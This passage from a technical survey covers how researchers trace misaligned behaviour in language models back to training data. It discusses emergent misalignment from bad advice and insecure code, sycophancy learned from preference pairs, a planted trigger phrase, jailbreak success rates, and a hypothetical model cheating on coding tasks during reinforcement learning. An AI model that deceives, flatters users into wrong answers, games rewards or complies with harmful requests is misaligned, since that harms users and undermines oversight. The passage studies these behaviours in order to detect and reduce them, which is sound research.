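A developer who saved copies of the model during training can also use the difference-in-differences design from *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024). It compares the change in performance on text the model has just trained on with the change over the same period on text it hasn't yet seen. Unlike most retraining methods, this measures memorisation in one particular model. The paper found that memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger Pythia models.

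### One outcome per example or one per run

Single-run designs work for memorisation because each record has its own score. A model-wide behaviour, such as the rate of misaligned answers, has only one value per trained model, so a single run probably can't separate the effects of the randomised documents on it. This limits the use of single-run designs in safety research, where they would otherwise be convenient because a developer could randomise some documents in a training run that was already planned. The limitation is an inference from the designs, and none of the papers above states it for misalignment.

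The table counts the outcomes when an experimenter studies 1,000 examples.

| Design | Models trained | Memorisation outcomes | Model-wide outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many runs, one example each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One run | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Zero runs | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |

Suppose a developer flips a coin for each of 1,000 documents to decide whether to include it, then trains one model on the 500 or so included. If memorisation scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and interference is weak, the difference in mean score between included and excluded documents has a standard error of about 0.013. The developer could easily detect an average effect of 0.05.

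Now suppose the same model gives misaligned answers 12% of the time. Even if the documents' effects simply add up, this gives one equation with 1,001 unknowns, which are the effects of the 1,000 documents and the starting rate. One document might have caused all 12 points, or 500 documents might have caused 0.024 points each. The rate might have been 12% without the documents. Testing the model on 10,000 prompts would measure the 12% to within a fraction of a point, but it wouldn't help distinguish between these explanations.

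Looking at the misalignment rate on each of a thousand prompts separately doesn't solve the problem either, because every rate comes from a model trained on the same 500 documents. The developer can use differences between prompts to learn about particular documents only by assuming in advance which documents affect which prompts.

Keinan and colleagues prove a similar result about the reverse task, guessing from the output which examples were included. If the output is only the number of included examples, the best guesses are hardly better than chance, and with 1,000 examples they would be right about 51% of the time. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) likewise concludes that a one-run audit needs at least as many independent sources of privacy noise as there are examples to guess.

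#### What more runs or more assumptions would buy

If each of $M$ runs includes a random half of the documents, the standard error of one document's estimated effect is about $2\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the misalignment rate between runs. If $\sigma$ is 5 percentage points and a document changes the rate by 0.1 points, reducing the standard error to half the effect takes 40,000 runs. The single leave-one-out effect calculated earlier required the same number, but these runs provide estimates for all 1,000 documents.

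If the developer assumed that only five documents matter, about 800 runs might be enough, judging by the number Lin and colleagues used in one test, but only if those five stood out as clearly as poisoned images do. The developer could also randomise all 1,000 documents as one group. Twelve runs with the group and twelve without would again give a standard error of about 2 points, but wouldn't show which documents were responsible.

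Researchers can run several experiments in a single training run if each has its own outcome and doesn't affect the others' outcomes. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, put ten experiments into the pretraining of language models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. In one, they added facts about fictional entities and then asked the model about them. In another, they planted a trigger phrase that made the model repeat its prompt. The ten experiments together changed 1.8% of the training data. Five of them repeated experiments that other researchers had run separately, and all five gave broadly the same results as before.

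Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the distribution of each one's outcome does not depend on which of the others are present. This is a no-interference assumption for whole experiments. To check it with little compute, they take a partly trained model, train it briefly on the data from one experiment, and measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They found no significant effect of one experiment on another. The same test detected interference between standard benchmarks, where training on the answers to an easy set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 points.

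They warn against combining experiments that target similar behaviours. Ten datasets that might each cause misalignment would all affect the same outcome, so one run couldn't separate their effects. Giving each dataset its own test questions wouldn't help much, because emergent misalignment spreads across topics.

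## Checking attribution scores by retraining models that become misaligned

An experimenter can test existing attribution scores with a few dozen training runs. For example, if the scores for a behaviour are accurate, removing the top-scored fifth of the data should reduce that behaviour, and retraining without that data shows whether it does. Several research groups have run such tests for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data.

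### Designing a retraining check

A thorough check compares a model trained on the full dataset with models trained on at least five kinds of altered dataset.

| Training data | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Everything except the highest-scored examples | Whether the behaviour depends on them when all the others are present |
| Everything except the lowest-scored examples | Whether they do nothing or hold the behaviour back |
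| Everything except a random selection of the same size | The effect of simply having less data |
| One slice of the ranking alone | Whether the slice can produce the behaviour by itself |
| Everything except a coherent group, such as all near-duplicates of a passage | Whether the group's effect differs from the sum of its members' scores |

Shrinking a dataset also shortens training, since one pass over fewer examples makes fewer parameter updates. Repeating the remaining examples keeps the number of updates constant, but then the model sees each example more often. Neither version is a perfect control, so it's best to run both.

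The length of training can change how examples interact. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) divided a set of arithmetic problems into eight groups and trained small models on all 256 combinations of groups, with three seeds each. Two of the groups were random halves of the hardest problems. Around the time the models learned to solve such problems, the two halves were complementary, but by the end of training they were redundant. Interactions accounted for up to about 66% of the variance in accuracy during training and about 22% at the end. A check that stops training early could therefore show the opposite kind of interference from one that trains longer.

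Each condition also needs several runs with different seeds, because the differences of interest are often only a few percentage points. Finally, the experimenter should test the models on some questions that were not used to compute the scores, since a good result might otherwise apply only to the questions that were.

### The linear datamodeling score

Removing the highest- and lowest-ranked examples tests only the extremes of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is a more general measure. It is the rank correlation, across random subsets of the training data, between each subset's summed attribution scores and the results of retraining on that subset. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced the LDS in *TRAK*. They use subsets of equal size and estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough to compute it.

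Noise between runs pulls the LDS towards zero. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that with $R$ runs per subset, the expected correlation is

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation without noise. The ratio $\lambda$ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets. (The formula is for ordinary correlation, and they convert the result to a rank correlation.) For a CIFAR-10 classifier they estimated a typical $\lambda$ of 3.43, so a single run per subset would show only 48% of the true correlation, and five runs would show 77%. For BERT on a question-answering task, $\lambda$ was 0.19 and a single run would show 92%. Training on more subsets doesn't remove this bias. With two runs per subset, however, one can estimate $\lambda$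 and correct for it, which let Vary and colleagues reproduce the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer training runs.

#### What random subsets miss

Attribution scores can have a high LDS and still be very wrong about groups of similar examples, because the random subsets used to compute LDS rarely leave out a whole group. LDS is also a rank correlation, so it ignores the size of the predictions, and scores that are all ten times too small get the same LDS as correct ones.

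The LDS also can't distinguish a behaviour that depends on the sum of the examples' scores from one that depends on their average. All the subsets are the same size, so dividing each sum by that size leaves the ranking unchanged. This limitation matters for misalignment data because, if the behaviour depends on the average, a random 5% of the data can have the same effect as all of it.

Interactions can also make the LDS useless even when the individual scores are exactly right. Heidari and colleagues give an example with four groups of training data, in which a model succeeds only if it trains on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4. By symmetry, every group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the predicted score for any two groups is 1/2. But four of the six pairs succeed, and only the pair of groups 1 and 2 and the pair of groups 3 and 4 fail. The LDS for pairs is undefined because all pairs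 have the same predicted score and so can't be ranked.

They found the same problem in trained models. One task required chaining several relations, with the data divided into eight groups. A datamodel that could represent interactions predicted retraining results with a rank correlation of 0.74. When they reduced the datamodel to one Shapley value per group and added up the values, the correlation fell to 0.39. However, they had designed this task to contain strong interactions. When they fine-tuned a model on factual associations instead, allowing for interactions raised the share of variance explained only from 58% to 67%.

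### Retraining on bad career advice

Paulo and colleagues ran most of this check on OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, using 5,900 pieces of bad career advice as training data. They asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions, ranging from what it would do as ruler of the world to how to put out burning oil. They sampled ten answers per question, and another language model rated each answer from 0 to 9. Answers rated below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, over 95% of the model's answers were aligned.

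To compute influence scores, they needed a gradient that represented misalignment. They took answers from the misaligned model and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its rating was from the average for that question. Subtracting the average removes what all the answers have in common, such as being written in English. They then applied the influence-function formula with an approximate Hessian. Scores based on only half the questions worked about as well when the models were tested on all 44.

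As a baseline, they ranked the same examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and replies. WildGuard correctly labels all the bad advice as unsafe, so they ranked the examples by the probabilities behind its labels. The table shows the results of removing 20% of the data, with twelve runs per condition.

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
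| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The influence scores therefore contain information that is mostly absent from the harmfulness ratings. Ranking examples by length or training loss had little or no predictive value. The results for bad advice about cars and education were similar.

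The most influential examples tend to be absurd, such as advising a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer to avoid formal education and spend six months watching home renovation shows. The least influential are often close to acceptable, such as recommending a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. In a separate analysis, influence correlated moderately with how wrong and how overconfident the advice was, but selecting data by qualities like these changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence.

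Paulo and colleagues also mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the influence scores. But removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores reduced misalignment slightly more than removing the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful. Recognising bad advice is evidently different from predicting how much it will affect the model.

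#### Training on one slice

A small fraction of the bad advice is enough to misalign the model. Training on a random 5% of it, or 295 examples, led to a slightly higher misalignment rate than training on the full dataset. Choosing the 5% by attribution score produced rates from about 20% to 60%.

Paulo and colleagues divided the ranking into ten equal slices and trained on each separately, to test the middle as well as the ends. The most influential tenth gave a rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential tenth a rate about 20 points lower. The rates in between mostly followed the predicted order. This is good evidence that the scores measure a gradual difference and don't just pick out a few unusual examples.

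### Many sufficient groups and few necessary ones

These results are hard to explain if the examples' effects add up. Fine-tuning on all the advice raised the misalignment rate by at least 40 points. If the effects added up, a random 20% of the data would account for about 8 points, but removing it made almost no difference. A random 5% would account for about 2 points, but training on it alone produced the whole increase. The dataset contains twenty separate groups of that size. Each could probably misalign the model on its own, so no single group is necessary when the rest are present.

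The least influential examples show a more surprising kind of interference, in which their effect changes sign depending on the other training data. Training on only this bad advice still makes the model misaligned. But removing it from the full dataset also raises the misalignment rate, so it lowers the rate when the other examples are present. No additive score can represent this change of sign, even in log-odds.

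A simple explanation is that, once there are enough examples, the rate depends on their average influence rather than the total. Mild bad advice is worse than none, but it dilutes more extreme advice. We can roughly check this with the ten slices. Suppose their rates rise in even steps from 20 points below the random baseline to 20 points above it. Removing the bottom two slices would then raise the average of the rest by about 4 points, and removing the top two would lower it by the same amount. The measured rate rose by almost 10 points and fell by 5, respectively. The predicted directions are right and the sizes are roughly right, but an average alone doesn't explain why removing the least influential examples had the larger effect.

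This is my reading of the results, and Paulo and colleagues don't propose it. If it's right, it is misleading to report the effect of removing the top 20% as "these examples caused 5 points of the misalignment." Those examples could cause a high rate of misalignment by themselves, and most of the misalignment remains without them because the other examples are also enough to cause it.

#### What remains confounded

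In the main experiments, models trained on less data are also trained for fewer updates. With 16 examples per update, the full dataset gives 369 updates, a 5% slice gives 19 and a 1% slice gives 4. The learning rate increases gradually over the first ten updates, so a model trained for one pass over 1% of the data never reaches the full rate. Such models showed little misalignment, as one would expect after so little training.

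When Paulo and colleagues repeated the data to keep the number of updates constant, training on the most influential 1% produced most of the full effect, while training on the least influential 1% barely raised the rate. The model saw each example about 100 times in these runs, which is very different from training on the full dataset. The gap between removing the most and the least influential examples hardly changed when the number of updates was constant, so shorter training can't explain it.

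How well the model learned the narrow task is a more serious confounder. Models trained on the full dataset gave bad career advice about 95% of the time, but those trained on only the least influential 20% did so just under 80% of the time. Some slices may therefore lead to less misalignment simply because they teach bad advice less effectively. One could test this by training on each slice until the models give bad career advice equally often, then comparing their answers to the other questions.

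The experiments also don't test interactions between particular kinds of example. As Paulo and colleagues acknowledge, the scores can't reveal them, and a slice of the ranking mixes examples of many kinds. A direct test would choose two coherent groups, $A$ and $B$, and compare four training sets:

$$f(N) - f(N \setminus A) - f(N \setminus B) + f(N \setminus (A \cup B)).$$

The interaction between two groups of examples is zero if their effects simply add. For a behaviour that both groups promote, it is negative if the groups are redundant and positive if they are complementary. Group $A$ might be all the advice to skip courses and qualifications, and group $B$ all the advice to lie in interviews. If the misalignment rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, twelve runs on each training set would estimate the interaction with a standard error of about 3 points. The test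 would detect a strong interaction but could easily miss one of a few points.

### Scores from a different model

Reusing one model's influence scores for other models would save a lot of work, but Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential examples differed between models. They tested ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all of which became misaligned after training on the bad advice.

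Scores from two fine-tuning runs of the same model with different seeds had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for advice about careers and education. Retraining is a better test than comparing scores, because the true influence of each example is unknown. Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data using another model's scores. The gap between removing the least and the most influential examples was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores, but it didn't disappear.

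Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, scores from the 14-billion-parameter model recovered only half of the gap for the 7-billion-parameter model. An auditor without access to a model could therefore use a substitute to find candidate examples, but should be cautious about claiming that those examples were the most influential in the original model.

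### Attributing a concept instead of an answer

An influence score also depends on how the analyst represents the behaviour. A gradient computed from a particular answer can give high scores to training examples that merely share its vocabulary. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the activation of a concept. They represent a trait such as "evil" by a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations $a(x;\theta)$, then replace the behaviour gradient with the gradient of $v^\top a(x;\theta)$ and leave the rest of the influence formula unchanged.

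Simplifying the formula gives two faster methods. Projection Difference measures how much further a training answer lies in the direction $v$ than the answer the model would have given anyway. Vector Filter skips the comparison and measures only how far the training answer lies in that direction. The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples, excluding the time spent preparing the Hessian for the two slowest.

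| Method | Time | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 1.0 |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds | 8.2 |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds | 20.4 |

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect maths answers. Half of each dataset was benign. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained the models and measured how evil or sycophantic the answers were. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions across the datasets and traits. The faster methods were competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the incorrect maths answers, which have little obvious connection with evil.

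These experiments test individual influence less well than the one with only bad advice. When half of the data is benign, a method can do well just by telling harmful examples from benign ones, and filtering also changes the proportion of harmful data. For insecure code, the "evil" score was about 1% after training on the full mixture and around 10% after training on a small, highly ranked subset. A few examples may be especially potent, but the benign half may also have been suppressing the effect of the insecure code. Comparing the subset with an equally large random sample of the insecure half would help separate these explanations.

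#### Removing groups that share a concept

Kowal and colleagues also grouped training examples using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's activations into features that often have a recognisable meaning. They added up influence by feature and looked at which features ranked highest for a question about violent revenge. Ordinary influence functions ranked features about legal terms, tax relief and dining highly, while Concept Influence ranked features about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highly.

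They then removed all the examples that activated the most influential features and retrained Qwen2.5-7B on the remaining opinions. Choosing the features by Concept Influence changed the "evil" score more than choosing them by ordinary influence, especially when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data. This experiment comes closer than the others to removing coherent groups, but it compares two ways of ranking features, so it doesn't show whether removing a whole group has a larger or smaller effect than its members' scores predict. Removing the same number of examples spread across many features would be a useful comparison.

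In a more realistic test, they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on a public collection of human-written conversations, a small part of which was toxic. Training on all of it raised a measure of conversational ability from 38 to 67 and the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on just the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same ability with an "evil" score of 0.8. The lower "evil" score may come partly from using less data, since the score generally rose with the amount of training data. The result still suggests that a filter that needs little compute can be useful even if its scores are poor estimates of causal effects.

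### Filtering a million instruction examples

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) applied a retraining check to Tulu 3, a dataset of 939,343 examples for teaching models to follow instructions. Fine-tuning on such data can make a model easier to manipulate into answering harmful requests, even if the examples look harmless. The researchers scored each example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of known unsafe answers. To save computation, they dropped the Hessian and used only the last four blocks of a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B. Scoring the whole dataset took about an hour on eight GPUs.

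They removed the highest-scoring 20% of the training data and trained four larger models on the rest. Their main measure was the success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The table gives averages over three seeds, with standard errors of 0.3 to 2.6 points.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by an AI judge | 20% removed by an earlier gradient method | 20% removed by the new scores |
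|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The new scores did best for every model, with little loss of ability on most benchmarks. But for the largest model, removing random examples achieved almost half the improvement, which shows why that comparison is necessary. The scores came from a different model than the ones trained, so they transferred well in this case.

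Removing more data did not always lower the attack success rate. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rate was 38.0% with all the data, 33.7% after removing 10%, and 30.3% after removing 20%, but it rose to 39.0% after removing 40%. Reddy and colleagues suggest that beyond 20% the filter starts to remove data that supports safety. At 20% it was already removing around 40% of two subsets that contain many refusals of harmful requests, so a larger cut may leave too few refusals for the model to learn from.

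Another possibility is that the examples interfere with one another, and those ranked between 20% and 40% might support safety only after the top 20% are gone. Removing only the 20–40% slice from the full dataset would help distinguish the explanations. If attacks became more successful, those examples support safety even when the top 20% are present. If nothing changed, their effect probably depends on what else is missing, but researchers would also need to compare against removing a random 40% to rule out an effect of dataset size.

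#### A gradient link without a retraining check

In the same study, Reddy and colleagues examined emergent misalignment from insecure code. They compared the gradients of 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code with those of harmful answers from models that had become misaligned. For a Mistral model, insecure code had the higher similarity in 86.5% of random pairs. For a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, not far above chance. Before the models were fine-tuned on insecure code, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%.

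The connection also depended on which model produced the harmful answers. The Mistral figure fell only to 83.2% with Qwen's answers. The Qwen figure fell to 24.7% with Mistral's answers, so secure code looked more similar to the harmful answers than insecure code did. The results show that gradients can reflect a connection between narrow training data and broad misbehaviour. But Reddy and colleagues didn't retrain the models without the highest-scoring code, so the results don't show how much misalignment any example caused.

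### How tasks and difficulty affect the spread

All of these checks average over a set of test questions, and the choice of questions can affect how influential a dataset appears. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, separated a question's subject from its task. They created harmful datasets for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). They fine-tuned a separate model on each dataset and tested it on all twelve combinations.

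Misalignment spread more easily to a new subject than to a new task. A model that had learned to give harmful medical tutoring was more likely to be harmful when tutoring about sport than when critiquing a medical text. But misalignment spread strongly between two of the tasks, advice and tutoring. Some questions were also easier than others to answer in a way that was harmful but still made sense. This may help explain why bad career advice had such a large effect in the experiments by Paulo and colleagues. Many of their 44 questions ask for advice, and misaligned answers were most common on questions about safety, where bad advice is easy to give.

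To study the effect of task difficulty, Askin and colleagues built an artificial language in which every task has two consistent sets of answers, and arbitrarily called one set misaligned. They trained a small model from scratch to give the aligned answers, then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers in one subject. Misalignment spread further to other subjects for tasks the model had originally learned well. The pattern was weaker but still present when they measured the spread relative to misalignment in the fine-tuning subject. There were only six tasks, so the pattern may not be reliable.

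The experiments also varied the share of pretraining data with misaligned answers, from 32.5% to 100%. As that share increased, misalignment in other subjects after the same kind of fine-tuning rose from about 7% to 15% for the hardest task, but stayed between 15% and 18% for the easiest. The effect of fine-tuning examples can therefore depend on the pretraining data, and removing fine-tuning examples can't reveal this form of interference. The experiments didn't combine harmful datasets for different tasks, so they don't show whether such datasets reinforce one another.

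A list of training texts can fail to fully describe the training data if another model provides the learning signal. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each word as well as the text. Askin and colleagues gave students the same prompts and varied both the teacher and the model that wrote the responses. With a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring, students gave misaligned answers about 52% of the time, whichever model had written the responses. With a teacher misaligned on sports summaries, the rate was 13% or 16%, depending on which model had written them. Two runs could use the same texts and differ by nearly 40 percentage points, so an attribution method for distilled models has to include the teacher among the possible causes.

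## Tracing harmful behaviour to preference data and reinforcement learning

After instruction fine-tuning, developers usually train a language model further with preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, both of which change what counts as a training example. In preference optimisation, an example is a pair of answers to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples during training, so an early example can affect which ones it generates later.

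### What a preference pair teaches

A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from a fine-tuned model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and trains a copy of it, $\pi_\theta$. For a prompt $p$ with accepted answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, define the margin

$$m(\theta) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid p)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid p)}\right],$$

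where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and it falls as the accepted answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The pair teaches the difference between its two answers, so the same accepted answer can teach different things depending on its partner.

Swapping the labels changes the sign of $m$. At the start of training the two models are identical and $m = 0$, so a pair's update to the parameters is proportional to $\frac{1}{2}\nabla m$, or to $-\frac{1}{2}\nabla m$ if its labels are swapped. Removing the pair eliminates its update, so to first order, swapping a pair changes the model twice as much as removing it.

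### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 7B that nobody had planted. This open language model has published checkpoints from before and after DPO. Both checkpoints refused a request for a message spreading lies about a competitor. When the request also set a 50-word limit, the earlier checkpoint still refused, but the later one complied 95% of the time. Adding a formatting instruction to many other harmful requests had a similar effect.

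To find the preference pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri compared activations, the model's internal numbers as it processes text:

1. They had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 for which only the later checkpoint, given a formatting instruction, produced a harmful answer.
2. For each of the 150, they ran both checkpoints' answers through the earlier checkpoint, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's. The mean of these differences is the behaviour direction, or probe.
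3. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the rejected answer's average activations from the accepted answer's in the same way.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between their difference and the probe.

As a check, they added the probe to the earlier checkpoint's activations. This made the checkpoint comply with harmful requests, but only when a formatting instruction was present.

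The ranking measures resemblance and ignores the rest of the dataset, so it can't show which pairs are redundant.

Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of its score, so the two ends of the ranking show opposite preferences. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complies with a crude or mocking request and the rejected answer refuses. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer refuses. The dataset therefore teaches both compliance and refusal, and the finished model's behaviour probably depends on how far the two effects cancel out.

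### What filtering, swapping and source removal identify

Xiao and Aranguri retrained the earlier checkpoint on altered versions of the preference data. They then took 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions from real conversations and sampled 100 answers to each. The reductions in the table are relative to retraining on the unaltered data.

| Change to the data | Pairs affected | Reduction in harmful answers |
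|---|---|---|
| Remove the top-ranked pairs | 30,000 | 63% |
| Swap the labels of the top-ranked pairs | 30,000 | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 source models | About 139,000, if all sources contributed equally | 84% |

#### Filtering

Removing the 30,000 pairs shows that much of the behaviour depended on this 8% of the data as a group when the other 92% was present, but not how much any single pair contributed. The model also became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, so part of the reduction in the behaviour may come from greater general caution.

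Xiao and Aranguri included a random removal of the same size as a control, but they plot the results without giving numerical values. They also compared two other rankings. One used GPT-5-mini to judge how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. The other, adapted from the LESS method, compared each pair's gradient with the gradients of 150 pairs constructed to reward the harmful behaviour.

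The probe gave the largest reduction when 30,000 pairs were removed, but the judge and the gradient method both did better at 3,000, the smallest number removed. The probe may therefore be better at finding many relevant pairs than at picking out the most potent ones. Once built, it cost about $30 to run on the whole dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

#### Swapping labels

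Under the first-order rule, swapping should have twice the effect of filtering. Applied directly to the rate of harmful answers, that would mean an impossible 126% reduction, so it makes more sense to apply the rule on a logarithmic scale. Filtering left 37% of the harmful answers, and doubling its effect on this scale would leave about 14%. Swapping left 22%, so it had a larger effect than filtering, but a smaller one than the rule predicts.

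Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the preference data contains systematically mislabelled pairs. Many of the top pairs do look mislabelled if the model is meant to refuse. The 78% reduction is weaker evidence, because a swapped pair actively trains the model to refuse. Swapping could therefore reduce compliance even if removing the original pair had no effect because other pairs reinforced the same behaviour.

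#### Removing sources

Twenty language models wrote the answers in the dataset. For each model, Xiao and Aranguri calculated the share of its accepted answers that appeared in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then dropped every pair that included an answer from any of the four models with the highest shares.

The post doesn't say how many pairs were dropped, but we can roughly estimate it. If each pair used two different models, chosen at random from the 20, the chance that neither was among the four would be $\frac{16}{20} \times \frac{15}{19} \approx 63\%$. That would mean dropping 37% of the dataset, or about 139,000 pairs, over four times as many as in the filtering experiment. The real number depends on how much each model contributed. We therefore can't conclude from the 84% that choosing data by source is more precise than choosing individual pairs. A useful control would remove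 the same number of pairs at random, or all pairs involving four other models.

The dropped group also included pairs that taught refusal, because one of the four models had written a harmful answer that was rejected. Dropping those pairs should have made compliance more likely. The 84% is the net effect of removing all the pairs together, so it doesn't show that most of them promoted the behaviour. Different rankings also picked different sets of four models, and the most effective set came from a variant of the probe. If the 84% comes from that set, it somewhat overstates the effect, because that set was the best of several tried on the same test prompts.

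### When the signal is spread across the dataset

The same probe method failed on a different behaviour. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often OLMo 3 7B gave up a correct answer after the user objected. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it. Removing the 60,000 pairs ranked highest by the probe, out of about 260,000, barely reduced the rate after DPO.

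Almost nothing in the data looks like the behaviour. Only 11 conversations involve a user correcting a fact, and the model doesn't give in to a false correction in any of them. Accepted answers endorse the user's view slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%).

The source of the answers was a much better guide. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the accepted answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and a random 75,000 of them were enough to match the model trained on all the data. These pairs are therefore highly redundant, like the bad career advice.

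Blank and colleagues also reversed the labels on all the pairs from these two models, and the rate fell to 0.6%. Removing every preference pair would only return the rate to 12%. The reversed pairs therefore trained the model to resist objections, which confirms that swapping labels can have effects that removing pairs can't.

To test the role of the sources, they kept the prompts and generated new answers with different combinations of models. This is a cleaner test than dropping a source, because the number of pairs and their topics stay the same. Across 15 combinations, the log ratio of the two sources' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. However, larger models also tended to be more sycophantic, so the ratio partly reflects a gap in size and ability. Fifteen combinations are too few to convincingly separate the effect of sycophancy from that of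 size and ability.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted answers alone produced less than half of the increase. The accepted and rejected answers in a pair therefore seem to complement each other, although the training method also differed.

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found a similar contrast between behaviours in supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on a sample of 25,000 examples, then removed the 10% or 25% that various methods ranked highest for a behaviour. For most behaviours, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid, this generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing random examples did. Deleting the bold markers from all the training data didn't reduce bold text either.

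Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the other behaviours but didn't increase refusal of harmful requests. Refusal did increase when the examples most relevant to it were added to the coding problems. Rosser and Lee suspect that the other behaviours already belonged to an assistant persona that almost any fine-tuning can bring out, while refusal has to come from particular examples. If they are right, this may be why filtering worked on OLMo 2, where the behaviour was a failure to refuse.

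### Interference through time in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers to prompts, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then generates the next batch of answers. A prompt with its sampled answer is called a rollout.

When we write $f(x)$, we assume we can remove example $i$ without changing the other examples, $x_{-i}$. But removing an early rollout changes the model that generates the later ones. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two counterfactuals. In a replay, we remove the rollout's effect on training but keep all the later rollouts. In the other, we also remove its effect, but let the changed model generate new later rollouts.

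A training example can make a behaviour more likely at first but less likely in the final model. Suppose one early rollout raises a model's chance of cheating on coding tasks from 10% to 30%. The developer then fixes the reward function so that it penalises cheating, and the model samples ten more rollouts. If at least one of them cheats, the penalty eliminates the behaviour. If none does, the chance of cheating stays where it was. The chance that at least one cheats is about 97% with the early rollout and 65% without it, so the early rollout makes the final model less likely to cheat.

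| | With the early rollout | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cheating before the next ten rollouts | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that none of the ten cheats | 2.8% | 34.9% |
| Expected final chance of cheating | 0.8% | 3.5% |

If the model writes new rollouts, removing the early one raises the expected final chance of cheating by 2.6 percentage points, because the cheating is less likely to be discovered. In a replay, the ten later rollouts stay the same. Removing the early one then makes no difference if any of them cheated, and lowers the final chance from 30% to 10% if none did. On average, removing it in the replay lowers the chance by 0.6 points. Rege proves that such a reversal can happen even in a learning problem with two choices and two rounds.

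The general formula is short. Let $c$ be a possible sequence of later rollouts. Change the early rollout's weight in training by $\epsilon$, and let $q_\epsilon(c)$ be the resulting probability of the sequence and $F_\epsilon(c)$ the final behaviour score. By the product rule, the expected score changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\sum_c q_\epsilon(c)F_\epsilon(c) = \sum_c q_\epsilon(c)\frac{dF_\epsilon(c)}{d\epsilon} + \sum_c \frac{dq_\epsilon(c)}{d\epsilon}F_\epsilon(c).$$

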